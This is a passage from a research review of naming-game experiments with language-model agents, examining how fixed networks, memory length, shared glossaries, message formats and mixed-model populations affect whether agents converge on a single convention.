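The same reasoning may explain why the centralised networks kept more conventions. For a camp to hold, each member needs at least two of its three neighbours inside it. The smallest such camp is a triangle, three agents who are all linked to each other. Two of the decentralised networks have no triangles, so their smallest possible camp is a ring of four or more agents. The centralised networks have many triangles, so they can have smaller camps and more of them.

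### The penalty for agents that bridge groups

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also looked at which agents failed most often. They measured each agent's betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other agents that run through it. An agent that connects two groups has high betweenness because most routes from one group to the other pass through it.

Within each of the eight networks, agents with higher betweenness had lower success rates. An agent whose betweenness was 0.1 above its network's average had a success rate about 5 percentage points lower with a window of two, and about 7 points lower with a window of five or ten.

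An agent with three neighbours can belong to at most three triangles. Each additional triangle was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points higher with a memory window of two, 12 points higher with a window of five and 13 points higher with a window of ten.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attribute the penalty to the conflicting choices that reach a bridge agent, which the agent retains for longer when its memory is longer. That may be part of the explanation, but some penalty is unavoidable once two groups have settled on different letters. A bridge agent with two neighbours in one group and one in the other must fail in at least a third of its interactions, however it chooses. If longer memory leaves more groups divided, it will increase the average penalty even if bridge agents choose no worse.

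### Whether the division would last

The runs stopped after 1,600 interactions, so the surviving conventions might still have been merging slowly. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert justify the run length by citing the N^1.4 law, which gives only about 49 interactions for 16 agents.

However, *Non equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, the source of that law, reports an exception for tight groups joined by single links. The centralised networks look more like this exception than the general case. On a ring, the classical naming game's time to consensus grows as N³. For 16 agents, N³ is 4,096, which is longer than the runs.

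Both laws leave out the constant, so the speed of domain walls in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* gives a better estimate. If 16 classical agents on a ring have split into two equal camps, one camp should take over after about 1,160 interactions on average, and roughly a quarter of such populations would still be divided after 1,600. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks have 24 links instead of 16, so each link is used less often and a wall would probably move more slowly. Some of their populations might therefore have stayed divided for the whole run even if the agents had followed the classical rules. The experiment had no classical agents on the same networks for comparison.

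The settling times help to separate the possibilities. A run that loses a convention for good after interaction 800 has a settling time above 800. The average settling time in the centralised networks with a window of ten was 190, so fewer than one run in four can have lost a convention in the second half. Walls moving randomly at the classical speed would have caused more late mergers than that. This is fairly good evidence that long memory stopped the merging, at least for the roughly 1,400 interactions (about 88 population rounds) after settling.

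With a window of two, the average of 926 means that many centralised runs were still losing conventions late in the run. Slow coarsening is the more natural explanation for these runs, and they might well have reached consensus if they had been longer.

Even the long-memory camps are unlikely to be permanent. Gemini's answers included some randomness, and a wall agent occasionally sees a misleading window, so a rare series of lapses could eventually remove a camp of three or four agents. Similarly, according to *Topological aspects of the multi-language phases of the Naming Game* (2016), local agreement in the classical game on networks with communities is temporary if the network is finite, but becomes fully stable in an infinitely large network if the communities are isolated enough. Repeating the experiment with larger groups of the same shape would show whether the camps last longer as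 they grow.

A count of letters also can't show whether the camps are frozen or the letters coexist while agents keep switching between them. This matters most for the decentralised networks with a window of ten, where success was lowest. The remaining failures there could come from camps with many links between them or from agents that were still switching. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert logged all 691,200 interactions, so they could check whether individual agents kept their letters.

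### Whether other models would do the same

All 432 runs used one model, Gemini. To test whether other models would choose similarly, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave two of them 240 histories from interactions 100 to 200, when most populations had not yet agreed. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

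This strong agreement on single choices doesn't establish that whole populations would behave alike. An agent makes about 200 choices in a run, so a 5% difference means about ten different choices per agent, each of which enters a partner's memory. The differences may also be concentrated in closely balanced histories, which the outcome at a domain wall depends on. When nine of the last ten partners chose M, almost any sensible rule picks M. The overall percentage doesn't show how often the models agree when the history is closely balanced.

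Small differences can matter because, under random pairing with a window of five, consensus can fail if agents repeat a stray word only slightly more than 10% of the time. But some of the 5% may be noise, since Gemini might give a different answer if asked twice. Asking it again would have provided a baseline. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert acknowledge that a full test would require rerunning all the simulations with each model.

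The three models are also all small and fast, and were prompted to return only a letter. Models that reason before choosing might detect that one neighbour keeps using another letter and respond differently.

A memory window of five and a few fixed neighbours are not enough to preserve rival conventions. When Passaro and colleagues gave each agent that window and four neighbours in larger networks, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ reached consensus in every run. But their agents had only two words to choose from, and their runs could last up to 1,000 times as many population rounds. They also linked agents at random, so the networks had few triangles in which a small group could keep its own convention.

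## Fixed neighbours against reshuffled ones: a direct test of the random-pairing assumption

Fixed networks can break two premises of the argument for consensus, because some agents interact more often than others and neighbours' memories grow alike. In October 2026 Passaro and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing fixed networks with reshuffled ones, in which agents keep the same number of links but change neighbours.

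Keeping neighbours fixed usually slowed agreement, as expected from the classical game. But for one pair of words, it produced consensus in populations that never reach it under random pairing.

### Three networks and a control

The agents follow the policies that Flint and colleagues measured for four models and eleven pairs of words. Passaro and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents, under random pairing and on three kinds of fixed network:

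- On the four-neighbour network, every agent has four links, to agents chosen at random.
- On the nearly equal network, every agent has at least four links and few have many more. With 10,000 agents, the average is 4.8.
- On the unequal network, every agent also has at least four links, but a few have up to 100. The average is 8.6.

Each combination of settings had 1,000 runs, or 300 with 100,000 agents. Each interaction used a randomly chosen link. Choosing a random agent and then one of its neighbours instead gave similar results.

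In the control, the program reshuffles all the links before every interaction. An agent with 50 links still plays over ten times as often as one with four, but its next partner doesn't depend on its last. If an effect disappears under reshuffling, it depends on agents keeping the same neighbours; if it remains, the number of links alone can explain it. On the four-neighbour network, reshuffling makes all partners equally likely, so the control is random pairing.

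### Where lasting neighbours slow agreement

The 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus differed in speed. For GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ, agreement was generally fastest under random pairing, followed by the unequal, nearly equal and four-neighbour networks.

The delay depended heavily on the word pair. On the four-neighbour network with 10,000 agents, QwQ took 1.3 times as long as under random pairing to choose between "American" and "Mexican", but 12.2 times as long for "he" and "she". Giving each agent more neighbours removed most of the delay. With 16 neighbours per agent, no word pair took QwQ more than 1.8 times as long as under random pairing, and with 256, none took more than 1.05 times as long.

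Because the reshuffled four-neighbour network is the same as random pairing, these ratios directly measure how much fixed neighbours slow consensus. They slowed it less on the unequal network, where reshuffling shortened the median time to consensus by 14% in a typical combination. The effect of reshuffling ranged from 55% faster to 27% slower. For the ten slowest combinations, reshuffling cut the time by 45%.

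This fits the classical account, in which neighbours agree early and their local agreements then hinder agreement across the population. Passaro and colleagues found evidence of the early agreement by tracking success separately for agents with many and few links. On the unequal network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 13 interactions per population round, and the least-connected half have about one. A memory of five interactions therefore covers less than half a round for the first group and about five rounds for the second.

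Despite this difference, the best-connected agents typically needed about two thirds as many population rounds to reach a given success rate. How long the population had been playing mattered more than how often an individual agent had played. With reshuffling, the least-connected agents took 15% longer to reach a 60% success rate and the best-connected took 4% longer, so keeping the same neighbours mainly helped agents with few links. At an 80% success rate, reshuffling barely changed the best-connected agents' lead.

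### Where the network changes the winner

Excluding the two Llama pairs that stay divided under random pairing, eight of the remaining nine do not follow the usual order of speeds. Two of these eight agree fastest under random pairing but show no clear order among the networks, three show no clear effect, and three reverse the order, so the four-neighbour network is the fastest.

With GPT-4o, the network can change which word wins. With 100,000 agents, "she" won every run under random pairing and "he" won every run on the four-neighbour network. This reversal was only partial with 1,000 agents. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs under random pairing, but "short" won at least 94.5% on the four-neighbour network and between 54% and 88% on the nearly equal network. The reversal became more consistent in larger populations, so chance can't explain it.

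For both pairs, consensus on either word is stable under random pairing, so the winner depends on how the population gets there. When the same two agents keep meeting, some histories become more common than under random pairing, and GPT-4o may respond to those histories differently. In both cases, the winner on the four-neighbour network was the word whose consensus recovers faster from stray uses of the other word, according to the stability figures from Flint and colleagues. This may be a clue, but it can't be a general rule, because GPT-4o populations choose "his" over "her" even though consensus on "her" recovers faster.

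A fixed network can also overturn an existing consensus. When Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 Llama agents in full agreement on "her", the agreement held under random pairing, but on all three fixed networks the population switched to "his" without an outside push. Measuring a policy and solving the random-pairing equations can therefore predict the wrong convention for a population with few links, even when consensus is certain.

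### The pair that fixed neighbours rescue

Under random pairing, large Llama populations never settle on "old" or "young", because neither consensus is stable. On the two networks with the fewest links, however, every run reached consensus.

| Network | Runs that agreed on "old" or "young" | Median population rounds, 1,000 agents | Median population rounds, 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairing | none | – | – |
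| Unequal | 7% with 1,000 agents, none with more | 594 | – |
| Nearly equal | all | 108 | 267 |
| Four-neighbour | all | 64 | 79 |
| Nearly equal, reshuffled | none | – | – |
| Four-neighbour, reshuffled | none | – | – |

The reshuffled results come from 300 runs for each network and population size. Passaro and colleagues also reshuffled links for Llama agents choosing between "White" and "African", and those populations still agreed every time, so reshuffling doesn't always prevent consensus.

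The failure on the reshuffled four-neighbour network was predictable, since reshuffling makes that network equivalent to random pairing. The nearly equal network is more informative because its agents keep their slightly different numbers of links after reshuffling, yet consensus disappears. Lasting neighbours are therefore necessary to restore consensus, but not sufficient, since they failed to restore it on the unequal network in larger populations.

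Random fluctuations can end active coexistence, but the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. On the four-neighbour network, having 100 times as many agents lengthened the median time by only 23%, so the times also rule out chance as the cause.

Smaller populations eventually agree whether neighbours are fixed or reshuffled, so Passaro and colleagues could measure how much sooner they agree with fixed neighbours. The table gives average times in population rounds.

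| Words | Agents | Four fixed neighbours | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "old"/"young" | 100 | 38 | 187 |
| "old"/"young" | 200 | 51 | 2,160 |
| "less"/"more" | 100 | 42 | 955 |
| "less"/"more" | 200 | 87 | 188,700 |

At these sizes, fixed neighbours help the "less"/"more" pair even more than the "old"/"young" pair, but large populations still rarely reach agreement on it. On the four-neighbour network, 10% of runs reached agreement with 1,000 agents and none did with 5,000 or more. On the other fixed networks, no run reached agreement at any of the four main sizes.

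The 10% success rate may be too low. The successful runs took a median of 508 population rounds, although the stated limit was 100,000. If each population had the same small chance of agreeing in every round, successes would be spread across the whole run, with a median in the tens of thousands. A median of 508 would make sense if the runs had stopped after about 1,000 rounds, the limit in the earlier study by Flint and colleagues. Then the average wait would be about 9,500 rounds, and nearly every population of 1,000 agents would have agreed within 100,000 rounds. The result for much larger populations would probably not change, because their wait would be far longer.

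It is also unclear why the unequal network fails, since it has both a few very well-connected agents and almost twice as many links per agent as the networks that succeed. In populations of 100 and 200 agents where every agent had the same number of neighbours, consensus took longer as that number increased, approaching the time it takes under random pairing. On a logarithmic scale, half of the rise had occurred by 8 to 13 neighbours and 90% by 34 to 46. Simulating "old" and "young" with at least 1,000 agents and eight or nine neighbours each would show whether the extra links are enough to prevent the rescue.

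### What might cause the rescue

The classical game gives little reason to expect that accounting for fixed neighbours would improve its predictions. When each interaction uses a random link, the game's commitment threshold is almost the same with fixed neighbours as under random pairing. Baronchelli and colleagues found this for random networks, and Brigatti and Hernández found it for a square grid.

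Passaro and colleagues show that lasting neighbours are necessary for consensus but don't derive how they produce it. Their network equations account for which agents are linked but still treat neighbours' memories as independent. If all agents on a four-neighbour network start alike, the equations reduce to those for random pairing, which predict a lasting mixture of "old" and "young". Passaro and colleagues mention a possible improvement called the pair approximation, which tracks the joint state of two neighbours. With 1,365 possible memories for each agent, a pair has about 1.9 million joint states.

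A simpler model shows that fixed neighbours can turn coexistence into consensus. In *Agent Based Models of Language Competition*, Vazquez, Castelló and San Miguel (2010) studied agents that each speak one of two languages and have no memory of past exchanges. To get an agent's chance of switching, the model raises the share of its neighbours who speak the other language to a power a, then multiplies the result by that language's prestige. When any agent can influence any other and a is below 1, both languages survive in a very large population.

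Vazquez and colleagues then gave one language a prestige of 0.6 and the other 0.4. In simulations where each agent had three fixed, randomly chosen neighbours, consensus on the higher-prestige language was stable at a = 0.3, but under full mixing it became stable only near a = 1. When the languages had equal prestige, consensus became stable only near a = 1 in both cases. Fixed neighbours therefore made coexistence harder only when one language had more prestige.

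The reason seems to be that a power below 1 exaggerates small shares. With a = 0.5, a language spoken by 1% of the population has ten times the influence of its share, and this advantage grows without limit as the language becomes rarer. The smallest nonzero share an agent with three neighbours can see is one third, which at a = 0.5 counts for only 1.7 times its size. But this can't be what happens with "old" and "young", because a language-model agent reads five past interactions under either kind of pairing, so one use of the rare word makes up a fifth of its partners' remembered choices in both cases.

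A more plausible explanation is that stray words spread at different rates. Under random pairing, stray uses of "old" grow slowly near consensus on "young". If an agent is equally likely to repeat a stray word on each of the five turns for which it remembers the mismatch, the measured growth rate implies that each stray use leads to about 1.15 more. The same calculation gives 1.6 to 1.7 near consensus on "less" or "more". Preventing about 15% of the repeats would stabilise consensus on "young", but stabilising "less" or "more" would require preventing more than a third.

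Fixed neighbours could prevent some repeat mismatches. After a mismatch on the four-neighbour network, each agent has a one in four chance of meeting the same partner next, and that partner already has the stray word in memory. Under random pairing in a large population, the next partner is almost always a different agent.

Repeated meetings can also have the opposite effect, because two neighbours who both remember a stray word might both say it and succeed. The policy determines which effect is stronger, so the calculation shows only why one pair could be easier to rescue than the other. Vazquez and colleagues tested stability by placing a single speaker of one language in a population that spoke the other and tracking whether the speaker's language spread. Repeating this experiment with Llama's policies on fixed and reshuffled networks would test the explanation.

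It might also account for Llama's unusual speeds. In the small populations above, fixed neighbours shortened the time to consensus on both divided pairs. For the three pairs that reverse the usual order, stray words may also spread too easily under random pairing, though not enough to prevent consensus.

### Why lasting neighbours divided the 16-agent networks

In the experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, fixed neighbours preserved rival conventions, especially when agents had long memories. The two studies differ in several ways, any of which could help explain their opposite results.

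One difference is that a small camp can hold out more easily in the 16-agent networks than in a large random network. In the 16-agent networks, a triangle is enough, because each member has two of its three neighbours in the camp. An agent with four neighbours needs three of them in its camp for a majority. The smallest group that meets this condition is four agents who are all linked to each other, and a large random network almost never contains one. It has only four or five triangles, whatever its size, whereas the centralised 16-agent networks have many for their size.

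The number of conventions matters too. Suppose each agent has four neighbours, and half the agents start with each of two words. An agent linked to another user of its word has three other neighbours, of whom 1.5 on average also use that word. Because this number is above 1, the users of each word form a connected cluster that spans a large network from the start. With ten letters and three neighbours, the agent has only two other neighbours, of whom 0.2 on average use the same letter, so the population starts as many tiny clusters, which can grow into separate camps.

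Shared preferences may also have helped the two-word populations agree. If agents everywhere lean towards the same word, domain walls move steadily into the other word's territory instead of wandering. Gemini initially favoured none of its ten letters, although interaction could have created a preference.

Population size alone is an unlikely explanation, because larger populations usually find agreement harder. The length of the runs could matter more. Many of the populations choosing between "old" and "young" on the nearly equal network would still have been divided if their runs had stopped after 100 population rounds, as the 16-agent runs did. But longer runs might not have changed the long-memory results on centralised networks much, since most of those populations stopped losing letters early on.

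The models' policies also differ. Gemini's choices resemble those of an agent that follows the majority in its memory, while Llama tends to copy its latest partner. Castellano, Loreto and colleagues, in *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks*, simulated simple, memoryless versions of both rules. Agents that copied a random neighbour always reached consensus in a finite population, but those that sided with the majority of their neighbours could get stuck before full agreement, more often in larger populations.

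That contrast can't explain all the results, because GPT-4o and Phi-4 also agreed on every network. For most of their word pairs, stray words die out quickly near consensus under random pairing, so these models don't readily abandon a word that most of their partners use.

Separate communities can preserve rival words even among classical agents, but none of the networks in the Passaro study contains them. Maity, Manoj and Mukherjee (2012), in *Opinion formation in time-varying social networks*, ran the classical game on 69 daily networks of face-to-face contact between visitors to an exhibition in Dublin. The time to consensus did not depend directly on the number of visitors. Consensus took longer when communities differed more in size, because the randomly chosen speakers came mostly from large communities that had already agreed.

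Simulating the measured two-word policies on the eight 16-agent networks would take very little computing. If the simulated populations still agreed, the ten letters or Gemini's policy would be the more likely cause of the division that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found. If they split into lasting camps, network structure would be enough to explain that division.

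## What the pairwise game leaves out of real agent populations

In the experiments so far, agents pick a word from a short list and learn whether it matched their partner's. Agents doing real work usually have more information. They may also read shared files, send each other messages and work alongside agents built on other models, and any of these could change whether a population settles on one convention.

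### A word list that everyone can read

Many agent systems include a common file, such as a glossary. In the classical game, the closest thing is the store of words that da Silva Filho, Brust and Ribeiro (2009), in *Consensus Dynamics in a non-deterministic Naming Game with Shared Memory*, gave their agents. The agents can read the store but not change it, and they consult it with probability λ at two points:

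- A speaker with an empty inventory takes a word from the store with probability λ. Otherwise it invents one.
- After a success, the two agents check the store with probability λ. If they check and don't find the word, they keep all their other words. In every other case they drop them.

In terms of the commitment probability, words in the store have β = 1 and words outside it have β = 1 − λ.

The simulations paired 100 agents at random, using stores of 1 to 500 words and 1,000 runs per setting. Every run reached consensus. With one word in the store, agents agreed faster the more often they consulted it. With several words, the time to consensus first rose and then fell as λ increased.

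The commitment probability β may explain this. At λ = 0 agents ignore the store, and at λ = 1 all their words come from it, so β is 1 in both cases. At intermediate values of λ, the population holds words from both inside and outside the store, and agents are slow to drop words that compete with the outside ones. A store with a single word avoids most of this delay, because every agent that takes its first word from the store starts with the same one.

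When λ was above 0.5, the winning word always came from the store. At lower values an outside word sometimes won, especially if the store was large.

A store could also keep a population divided. If only two words were left, neither of them in the store, and λ was above 2/3, their β would be below 1/3, and a large population would stay in active coexistence. This didn't happen in the simulations, probably because so many agents started with words from the store. But a glossary that lacks an entry for something might be worse than no glossary, if agents put off committing to a word until they find it there.

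No one appears to have run this game with language models, or with a store that agents can edit. In the closest experiments, by De Marzo and colleagues, every agent read a list of all current opinions. With most models, large groups could not reach unanimity.

### Message formats, personas and conversation

Agents that write in ordinary sentences may fail to coordinate because a partner can't tell which name they mean. *SIGN* (Zhang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested whether a fixed message format helps. Agents running Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, in populations of 12 or 24, were paired at random and chose from 12 names. Some replied in free text, and a decoder tried to extract a name from it. Others had to put the name in a short tag that a program could read.

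The table gives the average agreement for agents that remembered their partners' recent choices.

| Agents | Memory window | Free text | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 28% | 61% |
| 24 | 5 | 29% | 56% |
| 12 | 10 | 33% | 64% |
| 24 | 10 | 30% | 59% |

The fixed format roughly doubled agreement. The gain of up to 5.8 times reported in the abstract is for agents that had both the format and a memory, compared with agents that had neither.

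Part of the gain may come from the decoder. In the fixed-format condition, the program prompted the agent again after an invalid reply and, if necessary, filled in a random name. If agreement means the share of agents using the most common name, 12 agents choosing at random would average about 24%. Free-text agents without memory reached only 11%, which suggests that many of their replies contained no readable name.

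The fixed format also needed about a tenth as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as free text to reach 50% agreement. That comparison is hard to interpret because free-text populations averaged no more than one-third agreement.

The program also made some of the agents' decisions. After a mismatch, each agent adopted its partner's name with a set probability, and agreement fell slightly when this probability was raised. If both agents switch, they swap names and still disagree. At a probability of 50%, exactly one agent switches after half of the mismatches, but at 90% this happens after only 18% of them.

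No setting averaged close to full agreement, so a clear format is not enough for consensus. But Zhang and Woisetschläger's study is a student abstract with three runs per setting, and the runs may have been too short. The published algorithm pairs two agents in each of 300 steps, which is 25 population rounds for 12 agents and 12.5 for 24. When Bin Tareaf gave 24 Phi-3 Mini agents up to 125 population rounds, they formed a convention in 90% of runs, although every agent saw the names in the same order, which made agreement easier.

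Working agents usually also have a role or persona in their prompts, which can matter as much as the message format. In Bin Tareaf's study, populations of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters always formed a convention when given a self-interested persona and never did when given a plain one.

Free conversation is harder to study. Flint and colleagues ran a variant in which agents gave short reasons, and it still produced collective preferences. Those reasons become part of the partner's memory, so there is no longer a short list of possible memories, and researchers can't tabulate the policy and solve the equations. They have to query the model at every interaction, which limits how large a population they can run. Lasting division appeared only in large populations, so the most useful test would also require the most queries. No one has tested whether Llama agents that explained themselves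 could settle on "less" or "more".

### Different models in one population

Flint and colleagues used only populations of identical models and left mixed ones for later work. *Who Is the Influencer?* partly fills this gap with populations of eight agents from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own meaningless label, which filled all 20 places in its agents' memories at the start. In each interaction, a speaker said one label and the listener added it to its memory. Agents earned no points and did not know they were supposed to agree.

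In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often and the weakest model's least often. In groups with 12 agents from each of two models, the stronger model's label won 67% to 83% of runs, depending on the family. When three models of similar size from different families were mixed, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, close to an even split. Those shares add up to 100%, so these mixed groups apparently always reached a convention.

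The researchers explain the results by giving each model a strength w, which measures how much it exaggerates the majority in its memory. For two labels, their equation for the share x of the first label reduces to the rate

x(1 − x)(w₁x − w₂(1 − x))

The first label gains ground when w₁x is larger than w₂(1 − x). The estimated strengths were w₁ = 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and w₂ = 2.52 for the smallest. With those values, the larger model's label should spread in a big population if it starts with more than about 42% of the choices. In a population of 24, the smaller model's label can still win by chance.

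This equation can forecast which convention wins, but not whether the population splits. When both strengths are positive, any departure from the balance point grows, so the modeled population always ends in consensus. The strengths also came from the same runs that the equation describes, so its fit is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast of new runs would be.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that small mixed populations can agree on neutral labels. It doesn't show what happens when models given the same history favour different words. A simulation could easily test this with existing data, by giving half the agents Llama's measured policy for "less" and "more" and the other half GPT-4o's, but no one appears to have run one. The mean-field theory would need 2,730 equations for this mix instead of 1,365.

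Two other experiments mixed different kinds of participants, though not in the naming game. In *KoAGE* (2026), communities of four agents coined Korean names for unfamiliar things. Communities of four different models produced a shared name in 31 of 32 sessions, about as often as the best single-model communities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of those names. But a name counted as shared even if only two of the four agents reported it, so the other two could have used different names.

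*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports that groups of people and AI agents had more difficulty agreeing on a convention when the proportion of agents was intermediate. A few agents helped people agree on their own convention, and when agents were numerous, the group adopted the agents' convention. The agents favoured similar expressions from the start and rarely changed them, while people at first resisted expressions from partners they thought were AI. A population that mixes two AI models with strong, conflicting preferences might also have difficulty agreeing, but the experiments with neutral labels couldn't show this.

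### Agent communities outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents write the posts and comments, has a much larger population, but its agents rarely have the kind of exchange that the naming game assumes. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analysed the site's first three and a half days and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. An agent that gets no reply doesn't learn whether its word worked. About a third of the messages were exact copies of others.

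The links between agents on Moltbook would allow words to spread widely. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) describes a few large, connected communities and some very active agents at the centre. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) also reports isolated clusters at the edge, which could keep their own words.

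However, agents seem to learn little from each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*) found that agents on the site they studied barely adapted their posts to those of the agents they interacted with. New words and phrases kept replacing old ones, and no stable consensus formed on which agents or posts were influential. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory, but they didn't compare the site with one that had such a memory.

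Forums on Moltbook develop different vocabularies. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 of them for 18 weeks. The difference in word use between forums rose from 0.39 to 0.52, on a measure where zero means they use the same words equally often. Newcomers chose forums that already suited their way of writing, and agents that fitted in stayed slightly longer, but agents that stayed for a long time did not grow more alike.

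This process differs from the naming game, in which agents change their words after meeting others. It is also not evidence of rival conventions, since forums about cybersecurity and digital currency use different words mostly because they discuss different things. To show fragmentation, a study would have to find two groups that keep different names for the same thing, and none of these studies tested for that.

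Agents may also share a word but disagree about its meaning. The term "crustafarian", for followers of a religion that agents founded on Moltbook, spread to more than 80 forums. But Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, found that the contexts in which words appear changed about twice as much from week to week on Moltbook as on Reddit. The naming game can't represent this kind of instability, because its agents always know which object a word refers to. The measurement shows only that a word's typical context kept changing, though, not that separate groups gave the word different meanings.

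Longer simulations leave the same gap. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Agents in the Claude town cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, compared with roughly half in the mixed town. These votes show disagreement about what to do, which can persist even if everyone uses the same words.

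The researchers also recorded which relationships agents declared, such as "rival" or "collaborator". In the mixed town, agents declared 38% of the possible links. They picked the labels from a fixed list of 20, so these records can't show new conventions forming. Tracing competing names through the published logs might show that.

### How old the tested models are

Most naming-game experiments used models released in 2024 or 2025, even when the papers appeared in late 2026.

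| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Flint Ashery and colleagues | Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Flint and colleagues | Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Phi-4, QwQ-32B |
| Passaro and colleagues | the same four, through their measured policies |
| De Nobili and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, phi3 14B |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Tanaka | GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Zhang and Woisetschläger | Phi-3 Mini |
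| Bin Tareaf | twelve open models, including Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 |
| *Indirect tipping* | Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-4, Llama 3.2 3B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 |
| *Who Is the Influencer?* | seven families, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Only the last study used models from 2026, and it used them in mixed populations of at most 24 agents. No one appears to have used a 2026 model to repeat the experiments in which large populations stayed divided.

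The nearest test uses a different game. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) placed 36 agents on a network and had them all choose red or blue at the same time, for up to 50 turns. Agents saw their neighbours' colours and earned money only if the whole network agreed. Half would earn £0.20 if it agreed on red and £0.15 if it agreed on blue, and the other half the reverse.

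GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models did so in 165 of 2,160, mainly when every message went to the whole network. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up its preferred colour more readily than the older models did and followed the majority of its neighbours more closely.

Whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached consensus depended on the network. On a network of nine tight groups of four, with a single link from each group to the next, it never reached consensus unless neighbours could send each other messages. Even then, it only sometimes did, and later than on the other networks.

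If newer models generally follow the majority more closely, they may be less prone to the division seen in Llama populations under random pairing, because stray words would die out faster. On networks of tight groups, the same tendency could make division more likely, since each agent would stick to its own group's word. The result without messages fits this, although the competing payoffs, which the naming game lacks, also gave agents a reason not to switch.
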